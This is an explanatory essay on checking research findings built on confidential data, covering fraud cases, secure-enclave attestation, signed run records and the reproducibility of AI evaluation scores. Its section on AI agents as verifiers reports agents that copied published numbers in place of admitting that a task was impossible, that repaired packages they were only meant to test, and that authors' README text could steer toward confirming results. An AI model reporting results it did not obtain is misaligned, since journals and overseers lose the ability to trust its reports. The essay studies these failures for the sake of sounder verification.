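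Independent access would have been more complicated here than in the shops example, because Desai, one of the authors, owned the data provider, Surgisphere. A verifier who received the whole database directly from the company would still have depended on him. The reviewers needed to go to the hospitals that had supposedly supplied the data, which is presumably why they wanted the client contracts. With those, they could have called a few hospitals and asked whether they had supplied any records, without anyone opening a patient's file. Such calls could have raised the alarm, since NHS Scotland, which Surgisphere had described as a collaborator, later said it had never had a contract with the company.

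The reviewers never got the data, so they could not establish whether the records were invented. *The Lancet*'s editor nevertheless called the paper a fabrication.

Since September 2020, *The Lancet* has required more than one author to access and verify the data directly. When academics work with a company, at least one of those authors must be an academic, according to FDAnews' *The Lancet Bolsters Standards for Research Based on Real-World Data*. These rules would probably have caused problems for the Surgisphere studies much earlier, but they rely on authors to check each other.

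The rules also do nothing about what the referees missed. Offord's *The Lancet Alters Editorial Practices After Surgisphere Scandal* reports that Mario Malički, who co-edits a journal on research integrity, welcomed the rules but asked how the editors and reviewers, including a statistical reviewer, had overlooked what other researchers saw as soon as the paper came out. The blog post *Thank you, James Watson. Thank you, Peter Ellis* (2020) credits the two outsiders named in its title with the retraction.

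### The MIT paper on materials discovery

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper called *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described an experiment at a large, unnamed American company that gave 1,018 scientists an AI tool that suggested recipes for new materials. According to The Decoder, the paper reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents.

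The first serious doubts came from Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego. He thought the tool was too good for the date the company had supposedly introduced it. He also knew of only two American materials companies with that many scientists, 3M and Corning, and wondered why either would keep such a success secret. *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* (Dugan and Lahart, *Wall Street Journal*, 2025) reports that he wrote to two of the student's mentors, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, in January 2025. They took the matter to MIT's disciplinary committee the next month.

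In May, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It kept the outcome of its review confidential, citing student privacy laws and its own policy. Readers therefore have to trust MIT's judgement without seeing the evidence, much as they must trust a verifier who has worked with restricted data.

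3M and Corning told the *Journal* that they had not run the experiment or shared data with Toner-Rodgers. But he told other students that he had obtained real data from a company, and that when it wanted to withdraw, he faked the agreement allowing him to use the data.

A rerun of a file he supplied could have succeeded under either account. It would have caught him if he had no dataset, or one that did not match his tables, but he could have made one that did. Dugan and Lahart found that a draft from April 2024 described 421 teams of scientists and a draft from September described 221. Between the two drafts, the reported share of ideas that came from AI fell from more than three-quarters to 57%. A verifier who saw only the later draft would have had no reason to ask about these changes.

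Asking the company would have exposed the problem, whether the experiment never happened or Toner-Rodgers had real data without permission. Asking only to see the data use agreement would not have been enough, since he admitted to faking one.

The verifier would also have had to reach the right company. In January 2025 Corning complained to the World Intellectual Property Organization about the web domain corningresearch.com. The organization found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it. Whoever controls such a domain can send emails that appear to come from Corning. Dugan and Lahart do not report that he did so, but a verifier who wrote to a contact supplied by the author could be writing to the author without knowing it.

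This matters because authors sometimes introduce the journal to the company that holds the data, as they did for the eBay paper. There is no reason to doubt that paper, but a journal would be safer if it looked up the company's legal department itself and asked whether the project was genuine.

Even a strict journal check would have come late, because journals usually rerun code only after they conditionally accept a paper. The paper had been submitted to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, but no journal had published it, and a witness had already cited it in testimony to Congress the month it became public. An early certificate could have helped, but early certificates are voluntary, and someone who has invented data is unlikely to ask for a strict one.

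### Is a narrow check still worth having?

Vilhuber calls reproducibility "a very narrow criterion" but values a successful rerun as proof that the package is complete. He says that even when his team failed to get the data, it improved the access instructions by trying to follow them. Pérignon points out that when mistakes are found after publication, other researchers have to work out whether they were honest mistakes.

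For most papers this seems right. Missing files and broken code are common, and the studies of reproduction rates don't suggest that invented datasets are nearly as common. A check that fixes the ordinary problems can be worth doing even if a determined fraudster would pass it. It also makes fraud somewhat harder, because the fraudster has to build a dataset that produces every table in the paper and leave it with someone who may examine it later.

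The defence is much weaker when only the authors can ever get the data. Nobody else can then use the complete package to test the finding, and readers have more reason to wonder whether the data exist. The certificate doesn't help answer that question if the verifier worked from the author's own file, though many readers will probably assume it does.

cascad's grades do not make the difference clear. It gave its highest rating both to a paper whose data its reviewer got from CASD and to one that did not use CASD's data. A certificate could state who gave the verifier the data and whether anyone had confirmed them with the original source. Adding "data supplied by the author" would cost nothing, and readers would know that they still had to take the author's word for where the data came from.

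## Can hardware or software replace the person who reruns the code?

Hardware and software can do much of the work of a rerun, but they cannot yet replace the person. A computer can prove which program it ran, and an AI agent can often get a broken replication package working. A person still has to grant access to the data and establish that the data are genuine.

Such tools could help with many papers. In 2025 the American Economic Association's office assessed 384 papers, of which 62% used data with restricted access, according to Vilhuber's *TRACE* (2026). The office got private access to the data for 45% of these. The remaining papers number about 130, or about a third of the total, which is far more than the office sends to outside verifiers.

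### How a secure enclave works

Suppose the economist with the payroll records runs her code on a computer rented from a cloud company. The company's staff could normally read the computer's memory, and she could change a number before sending the results to the journal. A secure enclave, a hardware-protected area of the computer, should hide the data from the cloud company and expose any change she makes to the results.

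The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and decrypts it only inside the chip. Before storing a file on an ordinary disk, the enclave encrypts it with a key derived from the chip and the software the enclave is running. Only the same version of that software on the same processor can open the file, as Meißner, Engelmann and colleagues (2021) explain in *PeQES*.

The journal also needs evidence that the enclave ran the right program. As the software loads, the processor computes the software's hash, or digital fingerprint. The chip then produces an attestation, a short statement that contains the hash and is signed with a key that traces back to a secret the manufacturer fixed in the chip. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that the signature came from a genuine chip.

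A reader can then build the same software from the published package, compute its hash and compare it with the one in the attestation.

A hash of the software alone does not cover the results. The program inside the enclave also has to compute hashes of the data it reads and the results it writes, and include them in the signed statement. If C is the code, D the data and H the hash function, the statement should contain

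H(C), H(D) and H(C(D))

The reader can check H(C) against the published code and H(C(D)) against the published results, but cannot check H(D) without the data. The software that the chip hashes at the start also must not contain the confidential data, or no reader could build an identical copy of it.

### Whom the reader still has to trust

With an attestation, the reader no longer has to take anyone's word for which program ran, but has to trust that the chip's maker, Intel or AMD, designed it well and kept its secrets safe. The reader also relies on whoever controls the machine. Jiasun Li's *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2025) recommends cloud computers over authors' own, partly because a sophisticated author might tamper with hardware in her office.

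Attackers can sometimes infer what a program inside an enclave is doing from how long its operations take. Early versions of AMD's technology let a malicious cloud operator tamper with an enclave's memory. Manufacturers have fixed the flaws they know about, but Li concedes that others may remain. A successful attack on the hardware could expose the confidential data. If it revealed a signing key, someone could forge attestations for runs that never happened.

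Li thinks enclaves should be compared with the present system, in which an author only has to fool a busy human reviewer. Forging an attestation takes expertise in hardware security that few academic fraudsters have. This argument works well for typical finance papers, since hardly anyone would attack a processor to get one published, but it is weaker when the data are valuable enough to attract a well-funded attacker.

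### Letting authors prove their own runs

Li, of George Mason University, proposed in September 2025 that journals use enclaves, and revised the paper in March 2026. Once a journal accepts a paper, the author packs the code and the software it needs into a container, a bundle that should run the same way on any machine. The author runs the container in a cloud enclave and sends the journal the attestation with the replication package. The journal verifies the attestation in milliseconds instead of rerunning the code. Older enclaves often required programmers to rewrite their software, but newer ones protect a whole virtual machine, so ordinary research code can run unchanged.

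For a pilot, Li collected the 352 packages from volume 70 of *Management Science* and began working through them in order of publication. Dozens of high school students, none of whom had used an enclave before, ran the packages on Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. A run took 2.3 hours on average and needed 7–12% more time and computing resources than on an ordinary cloud machine.

| | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
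|---|---|---|
| Average cost per package, as stated | $1.35 | $1.80 |
| Success on the first run, as stated | 95% | 68% |
| Successes among the runs listed | 10 of 14 | 15 of 20 |
| Average cost of the successful runs listed | $0.91 | $2.05 |

The last two rows come from adding up the individual runs that Li lists, and they do not match the stated averages, perhaps because the averages include unlisted runs. Either way, an enclave costs a few dollars per paper. But the listed runs succeeded about equally often on both clouds, so there is little reason to accept Li's conclusion that Azure has the higher success rate.

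A run counted as a success if the code finished without anyone stepping in, so the success rates do not show how often the output matched the published tables.

The pilot did not test confidential data either. The students used packages that anyone can download from the journal's website, and Li attributes the failures mainly to missing software or to proprietary data that the students could not get. The papers that enclaves are meant to help most therefore had little chance of succeeding. A real test would need authors who hold confidential data and have permission to upload them to a commercial cloud, which many authors will not have. French tax files, for example, cannot leave CASD, so the centre would have to install the hardware itself.

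### What the savings leave out

*Management Science* now charges $79 per submission to fund its checks. Li compares this fee with the average cost of an enclave, which is $1.57 per accepted paper. Assuming the journal accepts 8% of submissions, Li converts this to about $0.13 per submission, roughly 1/600 of the fee.

The conversion is correct, but the $0.13 covers only computing and storage, while nearly all of cascad's cost per additional paper is labour. An enclave shifts some of that labour to the author, who has to build the container and fix whatever breaks. In the pilot, packages that combined several programming languages failed 27% of the time, against 14% for the others. Someone also has to compare the output with the manuscript and check that a stranger could learn from the README how to get the data.

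The author also controls the container, so she can include a dataset she cleaned by hand. A rerun from the raw data, like cascad's at CASD, would expose the manual cleaning.

Li also uses a simple model to argue that enclaves would deter almost all manipulation. Let B be the value of a publication to the author, S the penalty if the journal catches her, and ε the probability that a manipulated package still gets a valid attestation. She has no reason to cheat if

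(1 − ε)S ≥ εB

Forging an attestation is very hard, so Li sets ε close to zero, and even a tiny penalty is enough to deter it. This reasoning holds for an author who changes a table after running the code. But an author who invents her data does not need to forge anything. The enclave will run her code on the invented file and the chip will sign an accurate record of the run, so ε is 1. The condition becomes 0 ≥ B, which is false whenever the publication has any value to her.

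Li acknowledges that an attestation cannot show whether the code follows the method described in the paper, and points out that a data editor's rerun cannot show this either. Li also claims that an enclave gives the same guarantee as a data editor, but this is true only if the editor uses the author's own data file instead of getting the data from the provider.

### Connecting the proof to genuine data

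If the payroll company confirmed that the hash of the data, H(D), matches the file it gave the economist, readers would know that her published code had run on the company's file, even though nobody outside had seen it. This seems the best use of an enclave for company data, and it would be worth testing with a firm that has already refused to let a journal see its records.

Meißner and colleagues built a prototype, PeQES, that collects survey data inside an enclave. Researchers first submit the questionnaire and the analysis code. An ethics board approves them and checks the enclave's attestation. Participants' browsers encrypt their answers so that only the enclave can read them. When the survey closes, the enclave runs the analysis exactly once and gives the researchers only the output.

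A researcher using PeQES cannot edit an answer or drop inconvenient participants after seeing the results. She also cannot try 20 outcomes and report only one, because the analysis code is public before the survey starts. But she could fill in the questionnaire many times herself. Meißner and colleagues assume that participants are honest and leave the problem of fake ones to a separate login system. They also assume that nobody can break into the enclave. The method does not work for tax or payroll records, because they exist long before anyone plans a study.

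Another option is to deposit an encrypted copy of the data as soon as the researcher has them. *GOVERNR* (Datta, Chua and Gu, 2023) describes a tool that does this and has an outside service timestamp the file's hash. An auditor who later gets permission to open the file can confirm that it hasn't changed since. This would expose an author who altered her data after critics began asking questions, but it would not detect data that were already fake when she deposited them.

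### Records signed by the host

A reader could also trust the organisation whose computers the author used to run the code. TRACE, short for Transparency Certified, is a US project that sets out how such an organisation can vouch for a run. Vilhuber is one of its developers, and the National Science Foundation funded it from 2022 to 2025, according to CIRSS, a research centre at the University of Illinois.

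*TROV* (Li, McPhillips and colleagues, 2025) describes how the host's system records the hash of every file before and after the run. If a results table was absent before the run and present afterwards, and nobody else could add files in the meantime, the run must have produced it. The host signs this record, which includes the hashes of files it cannot publish, and an independent service confirms the date.

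The record also lists the conditions that the host enforced, and each claim in it needs a justification. For example, the claim that the record includes every input file depends partly on the program having had no internet connection, since it could otherwise have downloaded others. That depends on the host being able to cut the connection, and the host's certificate has to state that it can.

This approach suits secure data centres. The author has to run her code there anyway, so the centre could sign a record of the original run and nobody would need to repeat it. Vilhuber points out that a data centre has no stake in any particular paper. The centre also holds the original data, so it can vouch for the input files, which a chip cannot do. However, the record would not show where any files the author had edited by hand came from, so a rerun on a new machine is still the stricter test.

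The project's working system, SIVACOR, lets authors run a package and get a signed record before they submit a paper. Vilhuber estimates that 20–40% of submissions to the American Economic Association's journals could use it, and says that central banks and the World Bank are already building similar systems for their own restricted data. That estimate does not cover how much checking the records would save.

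A signed record is only as reliable as the host's procedures. One host may block the internet automatically, while another confirms that the user switched it off. TRACE allows a host to issue records for a documented manual procedure. The signature means that the organisation followed its stated process. Vilhuber says the record cannot confirm that the package is complete or that the analysis is correct, so a journal would still have to check both.

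Machine learning researchers tried a similar idea earlier. *BEAT* (2018) describes a European platform that hosts sensitive databases, such as biometric records, which only its administrators can copy. Users choose a database and supply an algorithm, and the platform runs the experiment. They can ask the platform to freeze everything that produced the result, so that others can rerun the experiment without seeing the data. They can also let others run their algorithm while keeping its source code private.

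### Checking a finding on request

A verification server stores the confidential data and reports whether a researcher's finding holds on those data. Researchers usually develop the finding on synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the patterns in the real ones.

Synthetic data are not good enough to publish from. Ito, Hsu and Ogata (2026), in *ReLEAF*, cite a study of school data in which only 36% of analyses run on synthetic records held up on the real ones. The method used in that study limits how much anyone can learn about a single pupil, which makes the synthetic data less accurate. The loss of accuracy is particularly bad in education, where datasets often have few pupils and many variables.

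ReLEAF therefore adds a second step. A researcher downloads the synthetic data, writes the analysis and sends the code with a request to run it on the real records. The researcher gets comments on the request from three AI models and can revise it. A person at the organisation that holds the data then reviews the request, runs the code and decides whether to release the output.

In a five-week trial, four graduate students used the system to study the reading habits and results of Japanese seventh graders. They made 38 requests, withdrew eight after reading the AI models' comments and had four rejected. They made requests more often as the trial went on. They did not think findings from synthetic data alone were fit to publish.

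The system spares researchers the wait for full access, which took 8 to 15 months at three British providers of health data, but a person still has to handle every request. With SIVACOR, researchers could test their code on stand-in data in an environment that matches the agency's, and the agency would get a signed record that the code ran. Agency staff would then be less likely to spend time on programs that crash.

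If a data provider offered this service for published papers, readers could change the original analysis as well as repeat it. Someone who doubted the French dividend paper could have asked for the main result without the mislabelled control variable, and would not have needed full access to the tax files. More people could also check a paper, as Vilhuber's argument about the threat of entry requires.

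However, the provider could not answer unlimited questions, because each result from the real data reveals a little more about the people in the data. Ito and colleagues acknowledge that the second step breaks the strict privacy guarantee of the first, and they propose estimating the total risk instead. A provider would presumably have to set a limit and decide whose requests to refuse.

### AI agents as verifiers

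AI agents that write and run code have become much better at rerunning research code. In 2024 the best agent solved 19% of the hardest tasks in CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published results. A later agent using Claude Opus 4.1 solved 51% of them. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues tested two newer agents on 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication (*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, 2026).

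The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They received the authors' code and data with identifying details removed, and could install software but not search the web. In ten of the tasks, restricted data or missing code made reproduction impossible, and the right answer was to say so. Alizadeh and colleagues ran the test with and without the paper.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
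| Tasks answered correctly, without the paper | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| Papers with every task correct, without the paper | 78.0% | 35.8% |
| Impossible tasks recognised, without the paper | 100% | 100% |
| Impossible tasks recognised, with the paper | 63.3% | 90.0% |

Apart from the ten impossible tasks, Alizadeh and colleagues kept only results that were identical all three times people ran the code. The first two rows therefore measure the agents' skill, not the quality of the research. If a journal had relied on Claude Code alone, it would have wrongly questioned about a fifth of these papers. That is tolerable if a person checks each problem the agent reports. Newer models may already do better.

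The last row is more worrying because, when the agents could read the paper, they sometimes took the published number from it instead of reporting that they could not run the analysis. Each agent tried the ten tasks three times, and Claude Code gave a wrong answer in 11 of its 30 attempts. The sample is small, but it includes the kind of paper whose data nobody can get. A journal could reduce this risk by keeping the paper from the agent and having a separate program compare the agent's numbers with the published ones.

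An agent can also be too helpful, repairing a package when it should only test it. Claude Code got every package to run by adding missing software and correcting file paths that worked only on the author's computer, but readers would still get the original, broken package. A journal that used an agent would need a list of the agent's repairs so that the author could make them in the published version.

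Alizadeh and colleagues also found that small changes to the instructions could push agents to look for an analysis that confirmed the paper's results. Authors write the README and the code comments, so a dishonest author might try to use them to influence the agent.

Some agents work without the original code. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences using large language models*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the paper, the data and one claim from each of 180 studies, and had it write its own analysis. For some studies the original data were unavailable, so the model used data from a replication. It produced a usable estimate for 169 studies. It reached the same conclusion as the original in 80% of these, but came very close to the original effect size in only 24%.

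This is a reanalysis rather than a rerun, so a different number does not mean that the authors made a mistake. People who reanalysed 82 of the studies came equally close to the original effect size in 28% of them, compared with 40% for the model. Holtdirk and colleagues caution that the model was told to test the paper's own claim, whereas the people may have chosen other reasonable methods. Such a reanalysis could still help an editor decide which papers to examine more closely.

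Neither study solved the access problem. An agent that runs on an AI company's servers would send confidential data outside the centre, which CASD does not allow. But Holtdirk and colleagues got similar results from GLM-5.1, a model that anyone can download. A secure data centre could install such a model on its own machines, with no internet connection, and have it try to rerun the code whenever an author finished a paper. The data owners would still have to approve this, and they would probably want an accredited person to take responsibility for what the agent does with the files.

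## What would it mean to reproduce an AI evaluation score?

Reproducing an AI evaluation score means that someone other than the original testers runs the same test on the same model and gets the reported score, within a margin fixed beforehand. cascad can compare an economist's tables number by number, because the same code on the same data should give the same results. But a language model may answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Its score also depends on a lot of software and settings that testers may forget to report.

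Suppose an institute writes 200 questions about dangerous pathogens, keeps them secret, and reports that a model answered 62% of them correctly. An outside verifier who gets permission to check this score needs to know what has to stay the same for a second test to count as a rerun, and how much the second score can differ from 62% and still reproduce the first.

### The parts of an evaluation pipeline

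An evaluation pipeline is everything that turns a model and test items into a score. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) list five parts that can make results vary between attempts: the task, the model with its tools, the outside services it uses, the software that runs the test, and the rule for judging whether an answer is correct. They note that most benchmarks do not measure how much each part contributes. For a rerun, it helps to divide the pipeline slightly differently.

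| Part | What has to stay fixed |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the precision at which the computer stores them |
| Items | The wording, any attached files and the version of the test |
| Prompts | Standing instructions and any worked examples that come before the question |
| Tools | What the model can use, what it can remember between steps, and its limits on time and memory |
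| Sampling settings | How much randomness goes into each answer, how long the model may reason, and how many attempts it gets |
| Grader | The answer key, program, person or model that marks the answers, with its instructions |
| Scoring rule | How the grades combine into a score, including refusals, timeouts and unreadable answers |

Results for Llama 3.1, a model anyone can download, show how much these details matter. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tested a compressed version on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, inside a secure enclave, and it scored 51.4%. Leaving out the answers their software could not read raised the score to 57.4%. They report 58.9% for the uncompressed version on a graphics processor, and compare this with a published score of 66.7% for a prompt with five worked examples. A verifier who knew only the names of the model and the exam would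 not know which of these scores to expect.

Test items change too. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests AI agents at a computer's command line. Some tasks of this kind break after release because other people update the software they rely on. Correcting the defects raised agents' scores by up to 12 percentage points but hardly changed their ranking.

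The configuration of the computer that runs the test can move a score by several points, sometimes by more than the gap between the top models, according to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026). Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to choose new limits on time, processing power and memory for version 4.0.

The institute can record a hash of each secret part, which identifies the exact version used without revealing it. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, the test code and the items to one overall result. But most leading models run only on their owners' computers, so the owners would have to agree to run them in a way that lets an outsider check their hashes.

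### One model with two scores

In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, depending on the harness, which is the software around the model. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both scores for a set of games that ARC Prize does not publish.

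ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can build on earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
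|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. The harness still accounts for nearly all of the gap, since at maximum effort the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%. But with the Standard harness, the effort setting alone changes the score by 45 points, so a certificate would have to state both the harness and the effort setting. ARC Prize gives no margin of error and does not explain why the model did better with no reasoning than with a little, so chance may have played a part.

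OpenAI had described the cause two months earlier, after its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly on the same benchmark. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game again after every move, while gradually losing the record of its moves. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs of GPT-6 Astra later showed a bigger effect.

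The software used to run a model on a test, called a harness, can help one model and hold another back. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested the coding model Devstral-2 with two harnesses on the same 500 programming tasks. It solved 63.5% with a harness they had written themselves and 34.9% with the other.

People easily compare scores from different harnesses by mistake. After the launch, many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's came from a different one. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage made the same mistake.

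GPT-6 Astra's two scores can both be right because they measure different things. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. For a test of dangerous abilities, the higher score is probably more relevant, since someone who wants to cause harm can choose whichever harness works best. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts different settings for different companies if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

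### Recompute, regrade or generate new answers

A verifier can repeat the whole pipeline or only its last steps. The least demanding check is to recompute the score from stored grades. The institute provides a list of 200 answers, each marked right or wrong, and the verifier applies the scoring rule to these grades. The result should match exactly. This catches a miscount, or an undeclared decision to leave out unreadable answers. But the verifier cannot tell whether the grades came from the model's answers or someone just typed them in.

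A stronger check is to regrade the stored answers. If the questions are multiple choice, the verifier compares each answer with the key and should again get an exact match. Longer answers need judgement, and testers increasingly use another AI model to grade them. The same answer can then get a different grade the second time.

Studies disagree about how often this happens. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had AI graders judge the same answers from MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, three times. The most consistent grader gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 14 graders on MT-Bench and found much higher consistency, between 0.917 and 0.992 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. The studies may have used different settings or asked for different kinds of judgement.

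Small differences between gradings can still matter when models have similar scores. For *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for the German public sector, one grader marked the same 200 answers per task ten times. The resulting uncertainty in the average was about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking.

A verifier can make regrading more consistent by turning down the grader's randomness. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested AI graders on school essays and found that the randomness setting accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated gradings. But changing the setting barely affected how harsh or lenient the graders were, so averaging many gradings only made a biased score more precise.

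A grader can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. Qwen 3 8B, one of the graders tested in *Reliability without Validity*, nearly always repeated its verdict on which of two answers was better. But on the harder of two benchmarks, its verdict changed in 37% of cases when the two answers swapped places. Regrading the answers in the same order would confirm nearly all its verdicts, so a verifier who wants to know whether the grades are right has to mark a sample independently.

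The strongest check is to ask the model the questions again and grade the new answers. Only this check shows that the model answers about 62% of the questions correctly. It comes closest to cascad's reruns from the raw data, because the verifier doesn't rely on anything the institute stored. It is also the only one of these checks in which two honest testers should expect different scores even with a perfect grader.

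### Why new answers differ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks an unlikely token. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, so one would expect identical answers to the same prompt.

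Bjarnason and colleagues measured the effect of this randomness. They tested three models with two harnesses at two temperatures, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the same 500 tasks. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Even at temperature 0, one model's score ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Two attempts at a task usually diverged within the first few percent of the text, and the agent often then pursued a different solution.

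A verifier who fixes the temperature at 0 to get more stable answers may also be testing a weaker system. One of the three models solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature but only 20.4% at 0.

Answers vary at temperature 0 because computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of addition. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because it has no room to store the 0.1 beside such a large number. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to servers processing several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, so the rounding in one user's answer depends on how busy the server is.

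The rounding usually makes no difference, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can determine which one the model picks. Thinking Machines Lab asked one model to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both answers would probably get the same grade, but in a long chain of reasoning a small change like this can lead to a different conclusion.

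In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) changed only the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size. Across 12 set-ups at temperature 0, one model's scores on the AIME'24 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 points. The competition has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than 3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's scores had a standard deviation of about 1 point. The variation almost disappeared when the computer stored numbers at twice the usual precision.

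Another fix is to make the chip add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers this way, but in a separate speed test the fix increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of this fix in free software for running open models. A verifier can use the fix on a computer they control but cannot impose it on a company that serves its model over the internet. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) also warns that a new chip, driver or software library can still change the numbers.

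*Stochastic CHAOS* also argues against forcing a model to give identical answers. This seems right for safety tests, because someone seeking dangerous help can ask more than once. With one of Bjarnason and colleagues' harnesses, a model solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times. Forcing identical answers would hide this range. It would be more useful for finding out why two runs differ.

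A company can also update or retire the model behind a product name, after which an outsider can only recompute or regrade. Some versions were never on sale. TNW reports that OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a hacking test from 5.5% to 11.5% after publication, and that the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy. OpenAI said that most evaluations carry noise of a few percentage points, depending on the model version, the harness and the run. But for a rerun, only the differences between runs count as noise, because changing the version or harness changes the test.

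### How close is close enough?

The verifier has to set a tolerance before generating new answers, or any result could pass. Suppose the model answers each of the institute's 100 easy questions correctly with probability 0.95 and each of its 100 hard ones with probability 0.29. On average it gets 95 + 29 = 124 of the 200 right, or 62%.

If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, the variance of that result is p(1 − p). The variances of independent answers add up, so the variance of the number correct in one run is

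100 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 100 × 0.29 × 0.71 = 4.75 + 20.59 = 25.34

The standard deviation is the square root, about 5.03 questions, or 2.52 percentage points. Two runs both vary, so their difference has twice the variance and a standard deviation of √2 × 2.52 = 3.56 points. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. Two single runs should therefore differ by no more than

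1.96 × 3.56 ≈ 7.0 points

in 95% of cases. If the institute and the verifier each average ten runs, the standard deviation shrinks by √10, and the tolerance becomes

7.0 / √10 ≈ 2.2 points

These probabilities are invented but realistic. With 500 questions in the same proportions, the standard deviation of a single run would be 1.6 points, within the range of 0.7 to 1.8 that Bjarnason and colleagues measured. It is also common for some questions to give the same result on every run while others vary. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one coding agent in which 15 of 32 test scenarios passed every time, one failed every time and the other 16 varied.

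A tolerance of 7 points is a weak check. If the institute had added 5 points to its score, a verifier comparing single runs would still pass the score about 71% of the time. With ten runs each and a tolerance of 2.2 points, the inflated score would pass less than 1% of the time. But repeating runs is expensive. ARC Prize's best run with the Standard harness cost $26,098, so ten would cost about $261,000, whereas cascad charges €500 to certify a paper.

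The verifier also cannot work out the tolerance from the score alone. If the model always answered the same 124 questions correctly and always failed the other 76, two runs would match exactly. If it had a 62% chance on every question, two runs could differ by 9.5 points. A common formula, which Mustahsan and colleagues also give, uses only the average score, so it gives the larger figure. To estimate the tolerance more accurately, the institute has to run the test several times and keep the grade for every question.

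Mustahsan and colleagues recommend spending a limited budget on more questions before more repeats. That is good advice for estimating a model's general ability, because a new set of questions might be easier or harder. But a verifier uses the same questions as the institute, so question difficulty adds nothing to the difference between their scores, and only more repeats can narrow the tolerance.

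Documentation may not even state how many items a test contains. According to TNW, Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra omitted this number for an internal test of how often the model makes things up. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate a tolerance for reproducing the score.

The calculation also assumes that the two sets of runs differ only by chance. If the verifier's chips round numbers differently, the scores from all ten runs could shift in the same direction, and averaging would not remove the shift. A failed check would then be a reason to compare the set-ups before accusing anyone of misreporting.

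### How hazardous test items differ from personal data

The institute can usually publish its 62% score, just as researchers can publish averages from tax files. A score for all 200 questions reveals very little about any one of them. A detailed breakdown by topic might be riskier, because someone could use it to choose a model for a particular dangerous task.

An economist can usually publish her code and withhold the data, but parts of the institute's code may be hazardous too, because a prompt may contain a worked example and the grader's instructions may contain the correct answer. Removing names does not help, because the content itself is dangerous. The institute could publish a package with harmless substitute questions, which would show that the software runs, much as artificial data do for an economics paper.

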